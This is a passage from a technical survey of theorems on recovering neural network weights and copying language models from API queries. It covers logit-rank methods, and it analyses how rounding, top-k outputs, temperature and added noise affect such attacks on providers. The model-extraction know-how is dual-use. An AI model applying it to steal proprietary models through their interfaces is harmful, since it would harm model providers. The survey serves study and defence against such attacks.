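The algorithm starts by averaging products of the outputs and certain functions of the inputs. Errors that are independent of the inputs and average zero tend to cancel in these averages. The result is a three-dimensional array whose components reveal the rows of V, except for their signs. With exact answers, the learner can find the signs from the pattern of zeros that each ReLU produces. Noise makes these zeros nonzero, so the noisy version tries both signs for each neuron and compares the average fit over many samples.

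The standard analysis of these averages requires a smooth activation function, but ReLU has a corner. In one step, Bakshi and colleagues therefore approximate ReLU by a polynomial and add a little Gaussian noise of their own to the samples. The noise makes the corner statistically undetectable, so the small model error is harmless.

Their second theorem allows any error matrix that is independent of the inputs. The errors no longer have to average zero, so a provider could add 1 to every answer. The guarantee is much weaker, though, because the learner finds weights that fit the noisy answers nearly as well as the true network does, but the theorem doesn't bound their distance from the true weights. The running time also contains the factor (κ/ε)^O(k²), where κ is the condition number and k is the number of hidden neurons. With κ = 10, ε = 0.1, k = 5 and an exponent of exactly k², this factor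 is 10⁵⁰. It arises because the algorithm compresses the output matrix to about k² numbers and then tries possible values for them.

Neither theorem covers rounding, because a rounding error depends on the output and therefore isn't independent of the input. The first algorithm may well work when the rounding step is small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorems do cover repeatable noise if the errors at different inputs are independent, because Gaussian inputs practically never repeat.

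A provider might instead falsify a few answers drastically and leave the rest alone. Bakshi and colleagues show that the algorithm can still recover the weights exactly when arbitrary errors hit a small constant fraction of the output values, chosen at random. It can identify the bad entries because the uncorrupted table has low rank. The theorem requires that the network have many more outputs than hidden neurons, that each neuron's influence be spread over many outputs, and that the columns of U be perpendicular to each other and of unit length.

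### From estimated curvature to weights

*Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner, 2019) extends recovery to a second hidden layer and lets the learner choose the queries. The network has m₀ neurons in its first hidden layer, m₁ ≤ m₀ in its second, and a single output. Its activation functions are smooth, and their first three derivatives are bounded. The proof derives the network's curvature from its outputs, a space of matrices from the curvature, and the weights from that space.

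For one hidden layer, we have already seen that the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is a weighted sum of terms a·aᵀ, one for each neuron's incoming weight vector a. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. With two hidden layers the chain rule produces many cross terms, but Fornasier and colleagues noticed that they regroup into

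∇²f(x) = Σᵢ γᵢ(x)·aᵢaᵢᵀ + Σⱼ τⱼ(x)·vⱼ(x)vⱼ(x)ᵀ

The γᵢ and τⱼ are numbers. Each second-layer neuron j has a vector vⱼ(x) = A·G(x)·bⱼ, where the columns of A are the first-layer weight vectors, bⱼ holds neuron j's own weights, and G(x) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the slopes of the first-layer activation functions at x.

Fornasier and colleagues scale the vⱼ at x = 0 to length one and call them entangled weights, because they mix the two layers. Suppose the first-layer weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second-layer neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8). If both first-layer activation functions have slope 1 at the origin, the entangled weight is (0.6, 0.8). If the second function's slope is 0.5 instead, the entangled weight points along (0.6, 0.4).

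Let W be the space of all weighted sums of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ, with the vⱼ taken at the origin. It has at most m₀ + m₁ dimensions. With 30 neurons in the first layer and 3 in the second, W has at most 33 dimensions, while the space of symmetric 30 × 30 matrices has 465. The Hessian at the origin lies in W. Hessians at other points lie near W, since only the vⱼ(x) change with x and the aᵢ stay fixed.

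The learner draws random points around the origin and estimates the Hessian at each from output differences with step h. In the 30-neuron example, this takes 496 queries per point. The learner then flattens each Hessian into a column, puts the columns side by side and keeps the m₀ + m₁ strongest directions, as with a table of logits. The result is an estimate Ŵ of W.

The error in Ŵ has two causes. Let D be the bound on the error in each estimated Hessian, which is proportional to h, and let S be a term for the drift of the vⱼ, which grows with the spread of the points. The theorem bounds the distance between W and Ŵ by

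(D + S) / (√(α/2) − D)

This has the same form as Wedin's bound, with a gap that depends on α, which measures how much the Hessians vary in their weakest relevant direction. Moving the points closer to the origin reduces the drift, but it also makes the Hessians more alike, which reduces α. Taking more points makes the bound more likely to hold, but doesn't remove S. Fornasier and colleagues describe the bound as pessimistic compared with their numerical experiments.

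The learner must still find the rank-one matrices in W, given only Ŵ. It looks for a matrix M in Ŵ that maximises the spectral norm (the largest absolute eigenvalue) among matrices whose squared eigenvalues sum to at most 1. Under this constraint, the spectral norm can reach 1 only if M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and therefore rank one. An equal mixture of two perpendicular rank-one matrices has two eigenvalues of about 0.71, so its spectral norm is also about 0.71.

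A small example shows how an error in the space becomes an error in the weights. Suppose W consists of the diagonal 2 × 2 matrices, so the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because of errors in the Hessians, the learner's Ŵ is instead the space of weighted sums of

[1, 0.05; 0.05, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Adding 0.0025 times the second matrix to the first gives [1, 0.05; 0.05, 0.0025], which equals w·wᵀ for w = (1, 0.05). The search finds this matrix and returns w, scaled to length one, in place of (1, 0). The other weight vector comes out correctly. An error of 0.05 in the space has produced an error of about 0.05 in one weight vector. In larger problems Ŵ usually contains no exact rank-one matrix, and the learner takes the leading eigenvector of the best approximation.

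The search works if the weight vectors are far enough apart. If two of them nearly coincide, mixtures of their rank-one matrices also score close to 1, and the search may stop at a mixture. Fornasier and colleagues guarantee stable recovery under conditions that the learner can check after computing Ŵ.

The guarantee doesn't cover the whole network. The learner still has to separate the first-layer weights from the entangled vectors, using a method the paper calls semi-heuristic. Gradient descent then estimates the shifts and slopes of the activation functions, and linear algebra gives the second-layer weights from vⱼ = A·G·bⱼ.

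All the errors in this theorem come from the method itself, through the finite step and the spread of the points. The same is true of the earlier one-layer result that it extends, which requires "exact point evaluations" and bounds the weight error by a multiple of h, so the learner can make that error as small as desired by shrinking h. If the answers are inexact, the learner faces the same trade-off over h as before, and at the best step D would grow as the cube root of the output error. The drift S would stay the same, so moderate rounding would make little difference when S dominates.

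### More than two hidden layers

Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, carry the same idea to deeper networks whose layers get narrower towards the output. The entangled weights of a layer now combine its own weight matrix with those of all the layers before it. For the third layer, for example, they are the columns of

V₃ = W₁·G₁·W₂·G₂·W₃

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices and G₁ and G₂ contain the slopes of the activation functions at a chosen point x*.

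The learner again queries the network around x*, and needs on the order of D² × m samples, where D is the number of inputs and m the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 200 neurons, this is about two million times an unspecified constant. The queries are nonadaptive, meaning the learner can choose them all before seeing any answers, so they could not be detected by checking whether queries depend on earlier answers.

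An efficient algorithm provably recovers the entangled weights stably. As before, the learner needs heuristics to assign them to layers, and fits the remaining scales and shifts by least squares. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, this procedure reconstructed networks with generic weights. A second network trained on the same kind of data fit well on average but had relatively large errors at some inputs.

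The method doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero except at the borders between linear regions. A wide finite difference could straddle a border and return a nonzero value, but the theorem's link between Hessians and weights would no longer hold. The theorem also doesn't account for rounded or perturbed answers. Like Hasan and Vassilev's local theorem for transformer blocks, it addresses stability only once the curvature estimates are good enough.

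Separating the layers again also adds error. The learner finds W₃ by solving V₃ = V₂·G₂·W₃, so the conditioning of V₂·G₂ determines how much an error in V₃ can grow. The condition number of a product of such matrices can be as large as the product of their condition numbers. V₂·G₂ contains four matrices (W₁, G₁, W₂ and G₂), so if each has a condition number of 3, the relative error can grow 81-fold. Each further layer adds two more matrices and multiplies the worst case by 9. The error may grow much less in real networks, since the worst directions of successive matrices don't have to align.

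### Errors that accumulate layer by layer

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overparameterization*, calculate how accurately an algorithm must recover each layer of a deep network when it works upwards from the input. Their theorem covers every weight, including the output weights, but only for an unusual class of networks. Each neuron raises its input to an even power of at least 4, the layers become narrower, there are no biases, and all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. These conditions make the output a convex function of the input, so the set of inputs with output at most 1 has no dents or holes, and a random walk can sample it efficiently.

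To recover the first layer, the learner draws random points from the set and estimates the gradient at each. Let W be the first-layer weight matrix, and suppose for simplicity that it is square. Since k is even, flipping the sign of any hidden neuron's input leaves the output unchanged, so correlations between different neurons average out to zero. The average of x·xᵀ over the points, Σₓ, and the corresponding average for gradients, Σ_g, then satisfy

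Σ_g·Σₓ = W·Θ·W⁻¹

where Θ is a diagonal matrix. The eigenvectors of the left side are the columns of W. To tell the columns apart, the entries of Θ must be well separated, and the theorem assumes a minimum gap between them. It also puts an upper limit on the condition number of each weight matrix.

To recover the next layer, the learner tries to query the rest of the network at a chosen hidden vector. The API accepts only ordinary inputs, so the learner uses the recovered first layer to compute an input that should produce that vector. If the recovered weights are slightly wrong, the input produces a slightly different hidden vector, and the API returns the output for that one instead. The learner therefore gets noisy answers about the remaining network, even though the API answers every query exactly.

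Tang and colleagues prove that the method still works if these errors are small enough. To recover layer ℓ to within τ, it is sufficient to know the earlier layers to within about

τ^(1 + 1/L) · r^(−ℓ/2)

where L is the number of weight layers and r is the width of the first hidden layer. The full result has an additional negative power of r, with an unspecified exponent, which makes the requirement stricter. The table leaves out this extra power and all the constants. It assumes six weight layers, r = 10 and a final error of 0.001.

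| Weight layer | Sufficient accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

In this example the requirement becomes a thousand times stricter with each layer towards the input, because an error in the first layer distorts every later query. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10⁻¹⁶, which would barely be enough for the first layer.

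The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the first-layer tolerance. In the full theorem, it contains the factor r^(L² + O(L)) and powers of the condition number that also grow with depth. Treating the network as an arbitrary polynomial would require far more queries, because it would replace the exponent L² with k^(L−1). For six layers and k = 4, the exponent would be 1,024 instead of 36. The tolerances are sufficient for one algorithm, but they don't prove that errors must grow this fast, and a better method might need less precision.

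The theorem assumes that the API's answers and all the arithmetic are exact. This matters because one step of the algorithm can greatly magnify errors. Even powers of real numbers are never negative, so the algorithm needs complex inputs to produce hidden vectors with negative entries. The API accepts only real inputs, so the algorithm computes the answer to a complex query from a weighted average of answers to real queries, multiplied by 2^q, where q = k^(L−1) is the degree of the network as a polynomial. With k = 4 and only four weight layers, q is 64, and this step can magnify an error in the API's answers by up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ times.

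## Learning language models from approximate logits

None of the weight-recovery theorems above applies to a whole transformer behind an ordinary API. A learner who wants only a functional copy can ignore the architecture and treat the language model as a probability distribution over texts. In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues proved that a learner can approximate this distribution by querying logits if the model is close enough to having low logit rank.

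### The logit matrix

Divide a text into a history h, which is its beginning, and a future f, which is what comes next. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange a model's logits in a table with one row for each history and one column for each pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is the centred logit of z after the text h∘f, which is h followed by f:

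L(z | h∘f) = log P(z | h∘f) − (the average of log P(z′ | h∘f) over all tokens z′)

Centring the logits removes the constant that softmax leaves undetermined. A model has logit rank d if the table has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

For example, suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and the model keeps a single number x, which starts at 1. Each a in the text halves x, and each b flips its sign. The centred logits for the next token are x for a and −x for b. The table gives the logits of a.

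| History | No future | Future a | Future b |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| ab | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| bb | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Every row is a multiple of the last row, so the rank is 1. A learner who knows the row for bb, and that the row for ab is −0.5 times that row, can predict what the model will do after ab without querying it.

Models of higher rank work the same way with more numbers. In their October 2025 paper, Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most d exactly when a simple machine with d hidden numbers can generate its texts. The machine computes the next token's logits as a linear function of the hidden numbers. After each new token, it updates those numbers by multiplying them by a matrix specific to that token.

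The table used to find a model's hidden size has single tokens as columns, and the shape of the last layer forces its rank to be low. The larger table has whole futures as columns and no such guarantee, so its rank has to be measured. Golowich and colleagues built tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures for five open models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For each future, they kept the model's 50 most likely next tokens. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most of the tables and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

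The value 1/2 matters because the squares of these singular values have a finite sum only if α is greater than 1/2. In that case, for any desired relative accuracy, a fixed rank is enough however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before training, so the model acquires this structure as it learns. The full table is far too large to compute, but the exponent hardly changed in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which suggests that it would also hold for the full table.

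An α of 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 0.5, though. By the paper's formula, the relative error of a rank-r table then falls as r^(−0.036), so halving the error requires a rank about 230 million times larger.

The linear relations between rows are still strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, then generated a continuation by combining those prompts' next-token logits with the same weights. They tested this on OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts and 15-token continuations. Even when they shuffled the other prompts into nonsense, the predictions were closer to the real model's than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. However, finding the weights required some queries that began with the target prompt.

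### What the learner receives and produces

The learner tries to find a distribution over texts of T tokens that is within a small total variation distance of the model's own. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. If the distance is 0.01, for example, the probability that a text mentions Paris differs by at most 0.01 between the copy and the original.

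The copy consists of stored logits for selected histories and futures, and a program that computes each new token from them. It is not a transformer, contains none of the original's weights, and may not even have low logit rank. The learner probably needs queries to build it, because even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parities, which researchers believe are intractable to learn from ordinary samples of text.

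Interface error enters through the ε-approximate logit oracle. If O(z | y) is the centred value that the interface returns for token z after text y, the interface has to satisfy

|O(z | y) − L(z | y)| ≤ ε for every text y and every token z

This is a uniform bound, so a single bad logit on a single text violates it.

### Basis histories

The algorithm is easiest to follow for a model of logit rank exactly d. For each position t, the learner samples many texts from the model and cuts them off just before t. From these truncated texts, or histories, it selects a small basis set so that the row of nearly every other history is a weighted sum of the basis rows, with no weight larger than 2 in absolute value.

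The limit on the weights keeps errors small. In the two-token language, the history aa could serve as the basis for texts of length two, but the row for bb is 4 times the row for aa, so an error of 0.01 in a logit after aa would become 0.04 after bb. If bb is the basis history instead, every other row is a smaller multiple of it, so the errors shrink.

To generate text, the copy tracks the weights that express the current text's row as a sum of basis histories' rows. Suppose this row is 0.5 times the row of basis history h₁ plus 0.3 times the row of h₂. The copy takes the same weighted sum of their next-token logits, applies softmax and draws a token. If the token is "the", the new text's row is 0.5 times the row of h₁∘the plus 0.3 times the row of h₂∘the. The copy then rewrites this sum using the rows of the basis histories for the next position.

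This simple version has two problems. The rows are too long to compare in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token futures. The weights can also grow at every step.

### Representative futures

Because the rows are long, the learner compares them on only a short list of futures for each position. Two weighted sums of rows may agree on every future in the list and disagree on others, so the choice of list matters.

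Sampling the futures in advance isn't reliable. Suppose two histories each allow two continuations, with logits (20, 0) after one history and (20, 10) after the other. Samples almost always show the first continuation after both histories, so the histories look identical. But if the algorithm later multiplies both pairs of logits by a weight of 1/20, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the first continuation has probability 0.73 in one case and 0.62 in the other. The algorithm can't predict which rare continuations it will need because that depends on weights that aren't known in advance.

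Golowich and colleagues instead have the learner add futures to its list when a test shows that the current ones are not enough. The learner samples fresh texts from the model and uses the current list to compute weights at each position. It then compares two ways of writing the row at each position, one in terms of the extended histories (such as h₁∘the) and one in terms of the new basis. The two should also agree on futures outside the list, so the learner tests them on the actual continuation of the sampled text, with every possible token at the end. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the learner adds that continuation to the list for the position, chooses new basis histories and starts again. It stops when no text in a batch exceeds the threshold.

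Low rank guarantees that this happens fairly soon. In a table of rank d, each future corresponds to a vector of d numbers, and so does the difference between the two weighted sums of rows. The difference on a given future is the inner product of these two vectors. If it is zero for every future on the list but not for the new one, the new future's vector can't be a linear combination of the listed vectors, because the inner product would be zero for any such combination. At most d vectors can be linearly independent, so with exact answers each position can fail at most d times.

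With inexact answers, a new vector may be almost a combination of the old ones and still cause a failure. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, limits the number of sufficiently large failures to about d times a logarithmic factor at each position, and so to about T·d times such a factor over all positions. The threshold for a failure has to be high enough that interface error alone doesn't cause vectors to be added endlessly.

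### The linear program

The growing weights would otherwise leave the method unable to tolerate noise. With 10 basis histories and weights of about 1 in each change of basis, the largest weight can grow up to tenfold per token. After 20 tokens it could reach 10²⁰, so an interface error of one part in ten billion would swamp the result.

The copy therefore doesn't update its weights one token at a time. Whenever it needs a new token, it recomputes the weights for all positions from the beginning of the text, by solving a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Let h_{s,i} be the i-th basis history for position s, c_{s,i} its weight and y_s the token at position s. Write L(h, f) for the centred logit of the last token of f after h and the rest of f. For every position s up to the current one, and every future f on the list for position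 s + 1, the weights must satisfy

Σᵢ c_{s,i}·L(h_{s,i}, y_s∘f) = Σᵢ c_{s+1,i}·L(h_{s+1,i}, f)

|c_{s,i}| ≤ 2

The equation is the change of basis described above, and the inequality prevents growth. The weights for the first position are fixed because every text starts from the same empty history.

A solution exists for nearly every typical text because the basis histories are chosen so that the text's true rows have suitable weights. The solver may find different weights, but this is harmless because the earlier tests show that, on typical text, the two sides of the equation nearly agree even on futures outside the list. The remaining disagreements add up from one position to the next instead of multiplying, so the average error in the next-token logits at position t is at most about t times the threshold.

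We can now follow interface error through to the copy. If each side of the equation has at most K terms, each weight is at most 2 and each logit is off by at most ε, the two sides can differ by 4Kε when the true rows agree exactly. The paper uses the same K to bound the number of rounds and the number of basis histories, and it is about T·d times a logarithm. The elliptical potential lemma requires a threshold about √d higher than 4Kε. Adding up the errors over all positions contributes another factor of about T². The copy's distance from the model is therefore at most about

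T³ · d^1.5 · ε

times constants and logarithms. This is a stability guarantee for functional copies. Halving the interface error halves the bound, and the length of the text enters as a power instead of an exponent.

### Low rank in probabilities

The algorithm follows the outline of an earlier one that needs much less from the interface but assumes more about the model. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) study tables whose entries are the probabilities P(f | h) instead of logits. Such a table has rank at most S if the text comes from a hidden Markov model with S states. A hidden Markov model is an early kind of language model that moves at random among its hidden states and emits a token at each step.

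In each query, Liu and Moitra's learner sends the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation, without any probabilities. From these continuations, it can build a copy of any distribution of rank S to within total variation distance η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. For models of this kind, the randomness of sampled text therefore raises the number of queries needed but does not prevent copying.

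Modern language models aren't of this kind. Golowich and colleagues point out that, among a reasonable number of histories sampled from such a model, the continuations likely after one are practically impossible after the others. For example, a passage that might well follow half a recipe has almost no chance of following half a court ruling. The rows of the probability table therefore barely overlap, and none is close to a weighted sum of the rest. Logits keep the differences between very unlikely continuations visible, so the rows can be related.

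Moving from probabilities to logits also ruled out the earlier method for controlling errors. After every token, Liu and Moitra correct the copy by projecting it onto the nearest allowed distribution in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This projection is a convex problem, and so can be solved efficiently, when the weights combine probabilities. It is no longer convex when they combine logits, so the linear program replaces it.

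### Model error and the choice of queries

Real models have only approximately low logit rank, and the definition of model error has to fit what researchers can measure. A model has ε-approximate logit rank d if, for every position s where a text can be cut, there is a table R_s of rank d such that for every later position t

average of |R_s(h, (f, z)) − L(z | h∘f)| ≤ ε

The average is over a random history h, future f and token z. The history h is the first s tokens of a text sampled from the model, with the last of them replaced by a token chosen uniformly from the vocabulary. The future f is tokens s + 1 to t − 1 of a second, independent text. The token z is also uniformly random. The theorem also limits the size of the numbers from which R_s is built, but the algorithm's complexity depends only logarithmically on this limit.

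The average error can be 0.001 even if one logit in every 10,000 is off by 10. A bound on average model error therefore allows such large errors, which the uniform bound on interface error would rule out. A learner that searches for futures on which its predictions fail may well find these errors, and could then keep adding futures without ever passing the test.

Liu and Moitra's method has no safeguard against this. It builds some of its queries token by token, and according to Golowich and colleagues, it may choose a token more than twice as often as the model would at each step. After 20 tokens, it could be sending a particular text a million times as often as the model would write it. The model's average behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves on such a text.

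The newer algorithm builds every query from the beginning of one text sampled from the model, one arbitrary token, and a middle piece of another sampled text. If words were tokens, the samples "The cat sat on the mat" and "My uncle repaired the old radio" could give the query "The cat sat purple old radio". The whole query is hardly typical text, but each sampled piece is typical, and the definition of model error measures the fit on exactly these combinations. The definition includes a uniformly random token because each query contains an arbitrary one.

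Even if the learner queries only such splices, a bound on the average error is weaker than a uniform bound. If the average error is ε, the chance that a given query is off by more than 0.1 can be as high as ε/0.1. Making it likely that none of a million queries is off by that much requires an ε well below 10⁻⁷. The algorithm can combine any two of its N sampled texts at any pair of positions, so the proof has to cover about N²T² combinations, and every choice of the arbitrary tokens. The bound on interface error already holds for every query, so the theorem tolerates far more interface error than model error.

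### How far the guarantee reaches

For a copy within distance δ of the model and a vocabulary of V tokens, the final theorem requires a model error of at most about

δ⁹ / (T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴)

The theorem assumes an exact interface, but the paper gives two limits on how much error the interface can have. A remark after the theorem sets the limit at the permitted model error. A footnote to the proof sets a much higher limit, about δ/(T³·d^1.5), which is the relevant one because it follows from the stability guarantee above. The table compares the two limits for texts of 100 tokens, rank 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a target distance of 0.1. It omits constants and logarithms, which would make both limits stricter.

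| | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| Interface error, on every logit | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Model error, on average | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |

Logits could meet the limit on interface error if they were computed and returned in 64-bit arithmetic, but not if they were returned in 32-bit. No real model comes close to meeting the limit on model error. Even for a model of exactly rank 1,000, the paper's bound on the number of queries would be about 10⁴⁷.

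Measurements of model error confirm how large the gap is. Golowich and colleagues sampled 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures from OLMo2-1b, following their definition, with lengths between 1 and 20 tokens. They approximated the table with tables of rank d, for d from 5 to 500. The average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), which is a drop of only about 37% over the whole range. At that rate, halving the error would take about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the rank.

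Doubling the rank d reduces the measured error by about 7% but makes the theorem's limit about 724 times stricter, so a higher rank doesn't help the model meet it. If the measured trend holds, the theorem gives no guarantee for OLMo2-1b at any rank.

Golowich and colleagues leave this gap as an open problem and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d. A learner could then make d as large as necessary. If the measured trend holds, however, reducing the error a thousandfold would still take 10³⁰ times the rank. Some polynomial dependence on text length and vocabulary size would also remain, which Golowich and colleagues note is unavoidable.

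The algorithm may work much better than its guarantee suggests. A simplified version, run on the small story-writing model TinyStories-8M, produced a copy of rank 4,000 that writes readable sentences, although one of the two samples in the paper includes the phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper". Readable text is weak evidence of a small total variation distance, but it shows that the method can extract something useful from a model that is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions.

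### Which interfaces the theorem covers

The paper doesn't discuss rounding, but its definition of interface error is precise enough to work out which interfaces qualify. The calculations below apply that definition and are not results from the paper.

If an interface returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, rounded with step s, each value is off by at most s/2, and so is their average. Centring subtracts the average from each value, so each centred logit is off by at most s/2 + s/2 = s. The interface is therefore an s-approximate logit oracle, and the theorem covers it if s is small enough. In the example above, s could be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹². Rounding to three decimals is more than 300 million times coarser, but it may still fail to protect the model, because the proof assumes the worst possible combination of errors, and rounding errors often partly cancel.

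The same argument covers deliberate noise. If a provider adds an error of at most b to every logit, the centred logits are off by at most 2b. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, but the largest of n independent errors is typically about σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. This is only 15.5σ even for 10⁵² returned values. The proof also requires repeated queries to get the same answer. If the noise changes with each query, the learner can store and reuse either the first answer or an average of several. Averaging also reduces the error.

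Rounding probabilities is very different from rounding their logarithms. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.001 on tokens of different probabilities.

| True probability | Rounded probability | Resulting error in the log-probability | Error if the log-probability is rounded instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6123 | 0.612 | 0.0005 | at most 0.0005 |
| 0.0123 | 0.012 | 0.025 | at most 0.0005 |
| 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.34 | at most 0.0005 |
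| 0.0004 | 0 | unbounded | at most 0.0005 |

An interface that rounds probabilities to three decimal places returns 0.0004 as 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the interface isn't an ε-approximate logit oracle for any ε. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0005 or more. In a vocabulary of 100,000, at least 98,000 tokens therefore come back as zero.

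The learner could replace the zeros with some small value such as 0.0005, but the true probability may be smaller by any factor. Centring then spreads the error to the other tokens. Suppose that 98,000 tokens each have a true probability of 10⁻⁸. Replacing it with 0.0005 raises each of their log-probabilities by about 10.8 and the average over the vocabulary by about 10.6. The centred logit of the most likely token is then off by about 10.6, even if the learner has its probability almost exactly right.

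An interface that returns only the top 5 or 20 log-probabilities falls outside the theorem for the same reason. The missing values have no lower bound, and the learner can't compute the average without them. The low-rank structure doesn't seem to depend on having every token, since Golowich and colleagues found it using 50 tokens per future. But they used the same 50 tokens for every history, whereas an API selects the top tokens separately for each complete text, which leaves different gaps in each row. If customers can also set a logit bias, a learner may be able to fill the gaps with further queries that bring the missing tokens into the list.

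A provider could also try to answer ordinary text accurately and distort only the answers to spliced text. The proof assumes accurate answers on typical text so that the copy resembles the model. It also assumes that all the answers, including those on splices, fit a single low-rank table, because otherwise the tests might never stop failing. Distorting the answers to splices would break the second assumption with little effect on most customers. But the provider would have to recognise the splices, and ordinary prompts can look like them because customers often paste an unrelated document after a question.

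Interfaces that return only text may still provide usable approximate logits if the customer controls the temperature τ, which divides all the logits before softmax. A learner can estimate logits by counting how often each token appears, but rare tokens require a huge number of samples. Golowich and colleagues show that if all the centred logits lie between −λ and λ, about e^(2λ)·V/ε² samples are enough to estimate the next-token logits after one text to within ε, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With λ = 10, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Setting τ = 10 brings the logits between −1 and 1. The learner must then estimate them to within 0.01, because multiplying them by 10 to recover the original logits also multiplies the error, but the number of samples still falls to about 7 × 10⁹.

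A provider can block this shortcut by capping the temperature or sampling only from the most likely tokens. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could learn such models from samples at the ordinary temperature without needing resources that grow exponentially with λ.

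## Lower bounds: how much protection noise can give

All the guarantees so far concern particular algorithms. If one algorithm fails at some level of noise, a better one might still succeed. A provider who relies on noise therefore needs a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm can recover the model from fewer than a certain number of queries.

### Telling two models apart

The simplest lower bounds come from a task easier than recovery, in which the learner knows that the provider is running one of two models, f or g, and only has to find out which. A learner who can recover the weights accurately enough to tell f from g can also solve this task, so recovery to that accuracy takes at least as many queries.

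Let the outputs of f and g differ by at most D on every query, and let the provider add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each answer. Each answer then comes from one of two bell curves whose centres are at most D apart. The KL divergence between the curves, which measures how much evidence one answer gives on average, is at most D²/(2σ²). Evidence from successive answers adds up, so after n queries the divergence is at most

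n · D² / (2σ²)

With D = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, each query adds at most 0.005 to the divergence, so reaching 1 takes at least 200 queries. The table shows how often the best possible test picks the wrong model when every query adds the full 0.005 and both models are equally likely at the start.

| Queries | Divergence | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 200 | 1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6% |
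| 2,200 | 11 | 1% |

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help the learner, because no query makes the outputs differ by more than D. The bound also can't be improved, because a learner who knows a query on which f and g differ by exactly D can achieve the error rates in the table by repeating that query.

The number of queries needed therefore grows as σ²/D². Ten times the noise requires a hundred times as many queries, but the number remains finite, so fresh noise slows recovery without preventing it.

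For slopes, this lower bound shows that no method can beat averaging by more than a constant factor when the noise is fresh and Gaussian. Two lines that cross at zero with slopes 2δ apart differ by at most 2δR on inputs between −R and R, so telling them apart takes on the order of σ²/(4δ²R²) queries. Making half the queries at each end of the range and averaging each half's answers estimates the slope with a standard error of δ after σ²/(δ²R²) queries.

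Badly conditioned weights take many more queries to recover. The two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + d·x₂) − ReLU(x₁), with d = 10⁻⁶, stays within 10⁻⁶ of the zero network when x₂ is between −1 and 1. With σ = 0.1, telling the two apart with a 1% error rate takes about 2 × 10¹¹ queries. Noise therefore best hides weights that barely affect the output.

Noise drawn evenly from a fixed interval protects the model far less than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, though honest customers get the same typical error. The protection is weaker because some answers rule out one of the models completely. With D = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.173 to 0.173, and only one model could have produced about 2.9% of the answers. About 130 queries then give a 1% error rate, compared with about 2,200 for Gaussian noise.

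### When no number of queries is enough

Bounded, repeatable error can permanently hide the difference between two models. Suppose every answer must stay within b of the truth, and the outputs of models f and g never differ by more than 2b. Whichever model it runs, the provider can return the average of f(x) and g(x), which is within b of both. The answers are then the same for both models, so the learner can't tell them apart however many queries it sends.

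A small error can hide a large difference in the weights. In the example by Berner and colleagues, one network has outputs within 0.001 of zero, but any two-neuron network that computes the same function has a weight of at least 1,000. With an error of 0.0005 per answer, no number of queries can distinguish this network from one whose weights are all zero.

Ordinary rounding usually hides less, because the provider doesn't choose the errors to make two particular models look alike. Rounding hides the difference between two models only if their rounded outputs match on every permitted query. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the rounded outputs differ near any input where one model's output crosses a rounding boundary and the other's isn't exactly on it. Token inputs are discrete and can miss these places, so two different language models may give the same rounded answers to every query.

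In either case, the provider has kept the weights secret but not the behaviour. If f and g differ by at most 2b, a thief who picks the wrong one still has a copy whose outputs are within 2b of the real model's, while a paying customer's answers may be off by b. With fresh noise, the learner in the first example may still confuse two models after 200 queries, but they differ by at most 0.01, a tenth of the typical error in a single answer, so either would serve as a functional copy.

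The argument gives a general limit on repeatable noise. If every answer is within b of f(x), then any function within b of every answer is within 2b of f. So a provider can't keep all its answers useful without also revealing useful information about f. The thief still has to find a function that fits the answers this closely, and a finite number of queries may not be enough to extend it to new inputs.

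### Weights from noisy sums

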